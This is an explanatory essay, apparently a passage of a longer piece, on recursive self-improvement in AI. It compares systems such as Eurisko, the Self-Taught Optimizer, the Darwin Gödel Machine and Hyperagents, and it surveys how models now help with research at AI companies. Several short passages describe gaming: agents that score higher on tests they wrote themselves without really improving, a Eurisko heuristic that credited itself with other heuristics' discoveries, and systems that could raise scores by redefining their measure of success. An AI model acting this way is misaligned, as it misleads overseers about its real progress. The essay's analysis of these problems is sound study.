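According to the survey, the self-improvement that researchers have demonstrated so far follows this ranking. Two of its main examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for Google's own AI infrastructure. At the other end of the ranking, the survey cites an influential finding that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

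Self-assessment seems to fail mainly because the same model makes the mistake and then grades it. One study in the survey found that rewards based on a model's confidence favour the errors it is most sure of. Having the model write tests doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents can score higher on tests they wrote without improving on a hidden evaluation, for instance because a test rests on the same mistaken assumption as the program.

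Chen and colleagues call the ranking a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Their sample of papers favours recent work, with 74% dating from 2026, and a single person corrected the automatic classification. They also can't observe AI companies' unpublished work.

The comparison has two further problems. Formal verifiers and tests exist mostly for mathematics and code, so the best results may come partly from the subject and not only from the grading signal. Researchers also need a reliable check to demonstrate an improvement, so real gains may go unnoticed where checks are poor. That would produce some of this pattern even if the grading signal made no difference to learning. One exception in the survey is a method that improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without a verifier.

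The Mirror Loop experiment comes closer to isolating the signal. It had models from three companies criticize their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round raised it again. This supports the ranking, but the experiment measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved, and a text may also stop changing because there is little left to fix.

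The evidence makes it likely that weak grading limits these systems, but there is too little of it to estimate how much each step up the ranking would improve them.

### What a system can do and what the test selects

The robots that failed in the hard maze used the same algorithm and settings as those that succeeded. Their networks could have learned the route, but progress was limited because selection by score kept favoring other routes.

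*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* separates two kinds of gain experimentally, using an agent that repairs small logical programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the agent examples of where its repairs had failed reduced the number of attempts it needed, but didn't change which tasks it could get accepted. Changing its permissions made a new target reachable, and a proof shows that no program could have reached this target through the old interface. The first kind of gain can continue for a long time under a fixed test without ever extending what that test accepts.

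A system's abilities can also exceed what the test selects for. In Levin's example, brains that evolved for jumping in trees still proved Fermat's theorem. Similarly, a module that passes the firm's test because it saves an hour may also handle snow. But nothing protects or builds on such by-products. If a later version saves another minute but can no longer handle snow, the rule will keep that version.

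Replacing the score can remove the ceiling, but it makes progress harder to measure. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that a gain in capability must be kept separate from a change in the definition of success, because otherwise a system can raise its score by changing how it is measured.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Decades of disappointing results led some AI researchers to conclude more generally that it is a mistake to expect any learning machine to improve itself without limit. They called this mistake the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall set out their case in 2007 before arguing against it.

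Animals learn only up to a clear limit, and AI programs had done no better. Lenat's Eurisko and his earlier program AM, which looked for interesting mathematical ideas, both started well and then stalled, and programs that evolve other programs hit a similar limit. There was also a theoretical argument that a learner fast enough to be useful can't be fully general. Every learner needs some bias about what to expect, because without one it has too many possibilities to search, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. Hall notes that Baum himself takes this view in *What is Thought?*.

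Hall accepts that many machines have stalled, but not that all must. He argues that if a growing search space always stopped progress, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He considers the scientific community an even better counterexample. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and eventually someone's assumptions fit the part of the world they are studying. He sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them.

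This is a good answer to the claim that every learner must stall early. It doesn't show that science has no limit, because science could have progressed for a few centuries without yet reaching one. Scientists have often changed their standards of evidence, which suggests that some tests have to change. But one can also describe them as keeping a single fixed test, whether a theory predicts what people observe, and revising everything below it.

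Chen and colleagues describe a modern version of the problem that Hall's community is supposed to solve. A system may have an honest, reliable evaluator and still keep answering a question that is no longer worth asking. They call this "frame lock-in" and think it is hard to detect because the system's own measurements all look good. Their ranking of ways to check an answer doesn't help, because it applies only after somebody has chosen the question.

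### Tests that need not run out

The firm could score its planner on each new day's deliveries instead of the 200 stored ones. The rule would be the same, but it would eventually snow, and the snow module would then lower the total. The score could still saturate if the planner found the best possible route every day. A test of how well a system predicts the world leaves much more room for improvement, because the system can get better as long as there is some regularity it hasn't learned.

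In support, Hall cites the mathematical result that Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction can find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and he takes this to rule out a proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. He rightly calls the result only "suggestive", since it doesn't show that a real system will find the next approximation. Predictive accuracy can also be a poor guide to what matters. A planner could improve its score by predicting the colour of every passing car, while a rare but important insight about snow would hardly affect its average score.

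Competition is another kind of open-ended test. "Keep the winner" is a fixed rule, but winning gets harder as the opponents improve. Evolution may have avoided Hall's early ceiling partly because what an organism needs to survive depends on the other organisms around it.

Artificial competitions have been less reliable, and Lehman and Stanley list several ways they stall. Competitors may settle into a mediocre balance, or one side may get so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from losing. They may also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but nobody gets better. In simulated worlds such as Tierra and PolyWorld, where digital creatures only had to survive and reproduce, innovation eventually slowed.

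Language models now train against copies of themselves in a similar way. In systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems at the limit of what another copy can solve, and both improve. Chen and colleagues report that this works very well where a program can check the answers. In other areas, the copy that sets the problems tends to keep setting a narrow range of problems that earn it rewards, and the other copy runs out of new things to learn. They cite a study that found that such systems collapse by default if they fail to control what enters their training data or to tie their rewards to something outside themselves. An endless supply of problems is therefore not enough without a reliable way to check the answers.

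A system can also improve its own test, using a second, fixed test to judge the changes. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that writes checkers for the work of AI agents. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one change to this software, and the change was kept only if the resulting checkers agreed better with official labels on a separate set of tasks. Four changes were kept. The checkers can improve a lot, but only as measured by the labels, so any mistake in the labels becomes the new limit. *VeriFine* (2026), which covers AI for robots and other physical tasks, uses people in place of the labels. When a system's judge approaches its limit, a small amount of well-chosen human guidance can recalibrate it.

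## Experiments that fix or free the improvement procedure

Even with a perfect test, a system can only choose among the changes it produces. If the parcel firm's planner always sends the language model the same poor request, it will have only bad modules to test each night, however accurately it measures them.

In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) survey self-improving robots and related software agents. They write that in most of this work, the procedure that produces and selects changes stays fixed, and that its effectiveness limits how much the system can gain. A few researchers have made the procedure itself editable, and some of them have also run the same system with the procedure frozen. Those comparisons come closest to measuring how much a fixed procedure reduces a system's gains.

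### Eurisko and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Lenat's 1970s mathematics program AM used heuristics (rules of thumb) that he had written and that the program couldn't change. AM eventually stalled, and he blamed the heuristics, because they didn't suit the new concepts it had reached. In Eurisko, which he described in 1983, he stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so one heuristic could operate on another. For example, if a rule occasionally gave a very good result but usually wasted time, Eurisko could make narrower versions of it and test whether any did better.

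Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game about space fleets. Lenat won the 1981 US championship with fleets he had designed using the program. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again.

It is hard to say how much of this came from heuristics that improved heuristics. Lenat went through the program's results by hand between runs, and he credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He doesn't seem to have run a version with frozen heuristics for comparison. In 1984, he and John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to Lisp, the language it was working in, because small changes to short Lisp programs often happen to produce meaningful mathematics. If so, part of the credit belongs to a layer that never changed. Lenat also gave Eurisko a small fixed layer at the top when he made some code impossible for the program to change, after one heuristic began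 crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and three colleagues introduced in 2023, is easier to assess. Its improver is a short program that receives another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so it can also receive its own code. It scores each new version of itself by how well the programs that version improves perform. The improver's code could change, while the language model and the scoring stayed fixed.

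Zelikman and his colleagues compared the rewritten improvers with the original one. Their main task was a puzzle much like the one Lu's learner faced, except that some of the answers are wrong. Average results rose over successive rewrites when the language model was GPT-4, but fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. An improver that GPT-4 had rewritten also beat the original on five tasks not used in the rewriting. These results suggest that an editable procedure is an advantage only if the language model is good enough to edit it well.

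### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and three others published the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model and a few tools to edit software, and stores it in an archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, and ask for one improvement, written up like a bug report.
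3. Have the parent edit its own code to carry out that instruction.
4. Score the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it still works.

The archive keeps weak agents too, because a weak agent may turn out to be a useful starting point, like the low-scoring places that Lehman and Stanley's robots had to pass through. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a rule for choosing parents that closely resembles DGM's. An agent with score *a* and *n* working children gets the weight

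w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − b))) × 1/(1 + n),

where *b* is the average score of the three best agents so far. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight. Suppose *b* is 0.60. An agent that scores 0.60 and already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores only 0.50 but has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose the weaker agent.

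The system could change the agent's code, including the tools the agent uses to edit itself. The language model, the tests, the rule for choosing parents and step 2 stayed fixed. Step 2 is part of the improvement procedure, so that procedure included a part that a person had written and the system couldn't change.

This mattered less than one might expect because the tests and the self-editing are both programming tasks. An agent that gets better at the tests usually gets better at step 3 too. Its ability to improve itself therefore grows, and the process is strongly self-improving even though one of its steps never changes.

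On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The 2025 paper also reports tests of two reduced versions, both of which did worse than the full system. In one, the first agent made all the edits, however good its descendants had become. In the other, there was no archive, and each new agent replaced its parent.

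### Hyperagents on coding

Zhang and colleagues regard step 2 as a bottleneck. They don't think adding a second system to improve it would solve the problem, because that system would also be fixed and would need a third. Instead, they combine two agents in one editable program. A *task agent* does the task, and a *meta agent* modifies the task agent and itself. The meta agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code, though it is also given the location of earlier results and the number of rounds remaining.

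In Hyperagents, the task agent belongs to the content base, and the meta agent is the improvement procedure. The program can't edit the language model, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. If "top level" means the selection rule and the score, the top level of Hyperagents is as fixed as Baum's auctioneer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every real system has some fixed boundary, and say their system moves that boundary outwards.

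For coding, they used the same language models and the same 80 rounds as the earlier DGM experiment. The Hyperagents figures are medians of five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| System | 50 training tasks, first agent | 50 training tasks, best agent | Full Polyglot, first agent | Full Polyglot, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, as its paper reported | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.142 | 0.307 |
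| Hyperagents | 0.140 | 0.340 (0.300–0.380) | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) |

Zhang and colleagues call DGM and Hyperagents comparable. DGM finished slightly ahead on both measures, and its score on the full benchmark lies above the whole Hyperagents interval. But Hyperagents started from a lower score on that benchmark and gained slightly more (0.183 against 0.165). Hyperagents also had no human-designed instruction step for coding.

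### Hyperagents beyond coding

The next experiments used two tasks in which skill at the task doesn't make a program better at editing itself. In the first, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that gets the robot's body as high as possible. Each run had 100 rounds and covered both tasks.

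DGM ran in its original form and in a customized form, for which people rewrote step 2 to suit the new tasks. Two reduced versions of Hyperagents had either a frozen meta agent or no archive. The table gives median scores on tasks that the agents had not seen during the run:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
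| Hyperagents, first meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, customized by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents beat the original DGM and both reduced versions of itself by statistically significant margins on both tasks. Its lead over the customized DGM was not significant on either task.

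The rise from zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement in reviewing, because the first agent scored 0.0 for not giving its answers in the required format. According to one agent's notes from a run, about half of the practice papers had been accepted. If the final test had the same mix, an agent that used the right format and guessed at random would score about 0.5. The hand-written reviewer's score of 0.630 is a more informative baseline, and the Hyperagents interval includes scores above and below it.

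The evaluation also exaggerated failures. Each new agent first attempted a few sample tasks in both subjects, and if it got nothing right in one of them, the system gave it zero on all the remaining tasks in both. So a version that had learned to write good robot rewards but still misformatted its reviews would get hardly any credit.

Hyperagents and the customized DGM had similar scores in the robot task, but the robot's behaviour differed. The obvious reward for height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to lower its body first, which the obvious reward penalizes. The final agents from Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that led to jumping, whereas those from the customized DGM often wrote rewards that led only to standing.

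All of these results come from five runs per method. The paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the test compares five pairs of runs, it can give *p* < 0.05 only if it is one-sided and all five pairs favor the same method.

### Whether a fixed procedure limits speed

In the coding experiment in *Hyperagents*, the Hyperagents system improved about as much over 80 rounds as DGM, even though only DGM had a fixed instruction step. That result doesn't support the abstract's claim that fixed, handcrafted mechanisms "fundamentally limit how fast such systems can improve". An editable procedure might produce larger gains in a longer run, but the experiment gives no sign of it.

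The customized DGM also counts against the claim. Its instruction step was as fixed as the original DGM's, but people had written it for the tasks at hand, and that was enough to bring its performance close to that of Hyperagents. The original DGM seems to have failed mainly because its instructions were about software bugs, and such instructions are of little use to a program that has to review papers.

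The frozen version of Hyperagents shows that a bad fixed improvement procedure holds a system back, but not that fixed procedures do so in general. It never got paper review working in most runs. However, its frozen meta agent had only been told to modify any part of the code, which is about as little guidance as an improvement procedure can have. Supporting the general claim would require evidence that a good fixed procedure also falls behind.

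The results better support the more modest claim that an editable procedure saves people from writing a good one for every new subject. That could still be very valuable, particularly for tasks where nobody knows what a good procedure looks like.

### Separating the improver from its products

A system that scores better after 100 rounds may have a better improver, or just a better task agent. An earlier section suggested separating the two by giving the improved improver its original content base again. Zhang and colleagues did almost exactly this. They took agents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new subject, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each new run had 50 rounds, during which the meta agent stayed frozen. In some runs they transferred only one of the two parts and put the original version of the other back.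 The scores are gains on unseen problems:

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Starting from the same original task agent, the evolved meta agents did far better than the original meta agent in every run. If the two were equally good, such a clean separation in favour of the evolved agents would happen about once in 252 tries. This is strong evidence that the improver itself had improved, and therefore that Hyperagents is strongly self-improving. It is also a working example of strong self-improvement under a fixed selection rule, which so far had been a theoretical possibility.

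The evolved meta agents had acquired some general working habits, as useful for grading mathematics as for reviewing papers. One wrote a program that recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were trending upwards. Another habit was to record conclusions as well as numbers. In one run, the agent noted that version 55 was accurate but too harsh, accepting only 25% of papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. When version 66 accepted 94%, the agent noted that the latest change had gone too far and set itself a target in between.

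The size of the improvement is less clear. The first task agent again scored zero because of the answer format, and the original meta agent rarely fixed this problem. In one run that transferred only the task agent, the original meta agent reached 0.56, so perhaps most of the score comes easily once the format is right. Zhang and colleagues also selected which agents to transfer. From each earlier run, they picked the one whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less weight to later generations.

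In a similar transfer test, the customized DGM's agents gained nothing in the new subject. But the test seems to have used DGM's original instructions rather than ones customized for grading, so the result may reflect those instructions more than the agents.

Another set of runs lasted 200 rounds and let the meta agent keep changing. The median score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) starting from scratch, and the difference was not significant. The transferred agents had reached 0.630 in only 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen. So once the system had a good improvement procedure, freezing it lowered its score very little. That result supports Baum more than the abstract does, although the good procedure existed only because an earlier run had allowed it to change. There may also have been little left to gain, because a grader written by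 experts scored 0.670 on the same problems.

Starting from that expert grader and using a transferred meta agent, the system raised the score to 0.700. On the full set of problems, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average size of the grading errors hardly changed (from 0.178 to 0.175). The new grader was much better at recognizing partly correct solutions and somewhat worse at recognizing fully correct ones.

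### Letting the system choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made part of the selection rule editable. The system began by choosing parents at random, and its newest agent could rewrite the way it chose them. The evaluation still stayed fixed. These are average scores over paper review and robot rewards:

| How the system chose parents | Score |
|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
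| At random to begin with, then by a rule it could edit | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| By the formula that people had written | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The system found sensible rules. In every run, it soon found a version of a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. Later it added bonuses for variety and for recent agents, and in some runs it explored more when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rules became too complicated and too sensitive.

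So far, letting the system edit this part of the top level has not beaten a simple fixed formula. The comparison is a little unfair because the editable rule started from random choice. A better experiment would start it from the human-written formula and test whether the system could improve on that.

### Skills and meta-skills

Other researchers have compared fixed and evolving improvers using written instructions instead of whole programs. A *skill* is a set of written instructions for a task, such as searching a house for a missing object. A *meta-skill* is a set of instructions for discovering and revising skills. SkillEvolver, a system from 2026, revises only the skills. MetaSkill-Evolve, also from 2026, revises the meta-skill as well, though more slowly. This meta-skill covers how to analyse failures, which past experience to consult, how to divide the budget and how to propose changes.

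Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, tested both against a method of their own, HMED, which also revises the meta-skill. The language model and the benchmarks stayed fixed. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world, ScienceWorld of simulated experiments, and BiomniBench-DA of biomedical data analysis. The scores, averaged over three runs, are out of 100:

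| Language model and benchmark | SkillEvolver | MetaSkill-Evolve | HMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 49.25 | 51.49 | 54.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, ScienceWorld | 20.59 | 20.84 | 22.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, BiomniBench-DA | 18.33 | 17.80 | 20.78 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ALFWorld | 76.87 | 76.49 | 80.60 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ScienceWorld | 24.30 | 28.70 | 32.47 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, BiomniBench-DA | 25.67 | 36.80 | 43.19 |

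MetaSkill-Evolve beat SkillEvolver in four of the six cases and lost narrowly in the other two. Some of the differences are tiny. Its 2.24-point lead with Qwen on ALFWorld's usual 134 test tasks amounts to three tasks. Its largest lead by far, 11 points, was on biomedical analysis with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where the same model also graded the answers. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, who had no particular reason to make MetaSkill-Evolve perform as well as it could.

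A second experiment by Feng and colleagues is closer to the transfer test for Hyperagents. They froze each final meta-skill, reset the collection of skills, and let the system discover skills from scratch on ALFWorld. With Qwen, MetaSkill-Evolve scored 49.25 and SkillEvolver 42.54. With DeepSeek, the scores were 76.12 and 73.13. Here the evolved meta-skill helped with both models, which suggests that some of MetaSkill-Evolve's gains came from a better improver.

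The evidence from other systems is mixed too. According to Zhou and colleagues, the SelfSearch experiments also compare an evolving improver with a fixed one. Rewriting its own diagnostic tools did not help VERSE in every setting. It keeps the old version whenever a new one fails its code checks or a test run. Results from MemEvolve and ALMA are harder to interpret because both systems change the improver and the parts that do the work at the same time, so nobody can tell which change caused a rise in the score.

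### The same start and the same budget

Zhou and colleagues propose a test for what they call *recursive gain*. It compares a revised improvement procedure with its predecessor. Both start from the same system with the same experience and get the same budget. The revised procedure passes if the system it produces scores higher than the one its predecessor produces. Every later revision has to beat its own predecessor in the same way, and the gain has to show across different tasks. A separate evaluator does the scoring, and the system can't read, train on or modify it.

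Suppose the parcel firm's program rewrites its nightly loop at the end of January. The planner saves 50 hours in January and 30 in February. The new loop might be worse, or the easy savings might be gone. To find out, the firm would restore the modules and the log as they were on 1 January, run each loop from that state for 31 nights, and compare the resulting planners on deliveries that neither loop has seen.

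Feng and colleagues found that the starting point matters a lot in practice. HMED returns to the situation that prompted a change in the meta-skill and runs the old and new versions from there. It usually repeats this from a second starting point and keeps the new version if it does better on average. They compared this method with a simpler one, which looks at how well the search went under the new meta-skill. Leaving out ties, the two methods gave opposite results in 15 of 33 cases on ALFWorld and 18 of 24 on ScienceWorld.

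Some of this disagreement may be noise in the comparison. In one run, each trial lasted only two steps, and the first revision HMED adopted had gained 0.04 from one starting point and nothing from the other. Choosing revisions this way also wasn't enough to produce a benefit. When HMED used the comparisons only to accept or reject changes, and not to guide the next proposal, it scored 49.25 on ALFWorld with Qwen, the same as SkillEvolver, which doesn't change its improver.

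The transfer test for Hyperagents meets several of the conditions for recursive gain. Both meta agents started from the same task agent, had the same number of rounds, and worked on a new subject with unseen test problems. But the test compared the first meta agent with one from much later, so it doesn't show that each revision was better than the last. Equal rounds also don't guarantee equal computation. An evolved agent may call the language model more often within a round, up to a time limit, which may account for some of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 100-round run on paper review and robot rewards uses about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but they leave a comparison at equal computation to future work.

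Zhou and colleagues conclude that the work they survey has not yet demonstrated recursive self-improvement in robots by their definition, which requires recursive gain. Testing for that gain is particularly difficult with robots, because every trial takes real time and nobody can reset the world exactly.

A system could also pass this test at every step without accelerating. If successive procedures produced planners that scored 60, 64, 66 and 67, each would beat its predecessor by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues saw improvement level off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed. They state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

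## Whether AI doing AI research is weak or strong self-improvement

The language models in the last section's experiments stayed frozen while the code or instructions around them changed. AI companies replace the model several times a year and use each new model to help build the next one. Whether this process is weak or strong self-improvement depends on what counts as the improver and whether the gains improve it.

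### The loop inside an AI company

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, one round looks roughly like this:

1. People choose what to work on.
2. People and models plan experiments. Models write much of the code and run many of the experiments.
3. People judge the results and decide which changes go into the next large training run.
4. The training run produces a new model.
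5. People test the new model and decide whether to use it.
6. Researchers switch to the new model for step 2.

The improver consists of the researchers, the models they work with, their software and their computers. The content base consists of research code, training data and training methods. A new model starts in the content base and joins the improver at step 6. That step makes the process strong self-improvement by Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, if the new model is better at research than the old one and the old one's work helped make it better. If a company sold its new models but its researchers kept using one from 2024, the process would be close to weak self-improvement.

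There is good evidence for the first condition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs have not sped up nearly as much. But the comparison between models is fair because the starting code and the checks stay the same.

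The second condition is harder to check, because new models also benefit from more computing power, more staff and more data.

People still control the top level, both the goal and the selection rule. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The tests and the basic way of training models change more slowly than the models do, and Anthropic notes that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. But people can revise all of this at any time, so current AI research doesn't test Baum's claim about a top level that never changes.

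### What "recursive self-improvement" should mean

Many people now use the term "self-improvement" for any AI work on AI. Some object that in 2008 Yudkowsky meant something narrower, a program that rewrites the algorithm it is running. Language models can do little of this because they have no special access to how their own parameters produce their behaviour. A model may be able to detect that its working memory is too small without being able to identify how to enlarge it. A programmer can change an ordinary program's code without changing its data, but a neural network mixes the two in its parameters. Checking that a change preserves some important property could therefore be about as complicated as the network itself.

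On this view, models do AI research much as people do. They curate data, tune settings, build training exercises and check whether scores go up. The result is usually a separate model, not an altered version of the one that did the research. Those who stress this difference expect slower feedback than from a mind that edits itself, and they don't think old arguments about self-editing minds apply to models doing AI research.

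Others see a difference of degree. Claude Code, the tool Claude uses to program, helps write its own next version, so part of the loop already exists, though people complete it. Critics reply that a model can get better without any recursion. When researchers train a model on its own corrected answers, the model improves, but the researchers are the ones improving it. The loop becomes recursive if the model then uses its better reasoning to help design the next training method.

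AI companies' use of the term "recursive self-improvement" does little to clarify its definition. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI's post uses the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out, and Willison (2026) joked on his weblog that it is the company's "new AGI". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid the term and ask instead whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stopped growing.

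| Definition | Met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Gains in the content base make the improver more intelligent (Yudkowsky, 2002) | Probably, to some degree |
| A program rewrites the algorithm it is running on | No |
| A system builds its successor without people (Anthropic) | No |
| Progress would accelerate with outside inputs held constant (Cunningham and colleagues) | Probably not yet |

The narrow definition captures a real difference in depth and probably in speed, since training a new model takes much longer than editing a line of code. But that difference doesn't make automated research weak self-improvement. Yudkowsky applied his distinction to evolution and human culture, which aren't single minds either, and his definition doesn't require the improver to be the same individual from one round to the next.

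### How much of the work models do

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts only lines that the company can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than a fifth by hand.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which covers research work beyond coding. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.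 The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5.

The index relies on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that in July Anthropic sampled a fifth of its activity each week, and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Claude is therefore helping to measure its own contribution. The index can also easily miss work that leaves no written record, such as an idea someone has on the way home. Anthropic did check whether people had moved on to entirely new kinds of task since January, and found no increase.

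The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because AL4 is a threshold. If Claude went from doing 70% of a typical task to 80%, and the raters set the threshold at 75%, a large share of tasks would cross it at about the same time.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though this figure includes time spent on dead ends. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025.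 High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In a repeat of the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Models seem to be getting better at spotting a bad plan, but they were far from matching people at their best.

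### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company itself thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Kwa (2026) estimated what it might mean for research. (Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.)

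If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps only with that half, then in a standard economic model, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The gain is less than eightfold because AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after allowing for AI writing longer code than people do for the same purpose and for code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as a tool for displaying a project's to-do list.

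Research also needs computing power for experiments, so research speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. A rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt is that the speed of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55. By this rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take researchers 3.5 times as productive.

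This roughly agrees with Anthropic's statements. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that the acceleration from AI was well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The speed-up was mainly in engineering, not research judgment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but still did not believe the pace had doubled.

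Employees give higher figures. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and such estimates can be unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and said the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot well before AI automates all of it.

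### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even strong self-improvement may not accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research accelerates by itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms and total research effort have both been tripling every year. If so, doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, judging by how scores have risen with computing power. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

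For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would then raise research effort by only about half. This feedback speeds up progress, but it corresponds to *p* below 1 in the worked model, so growth would gradually slow if staff and computing power were held constant.

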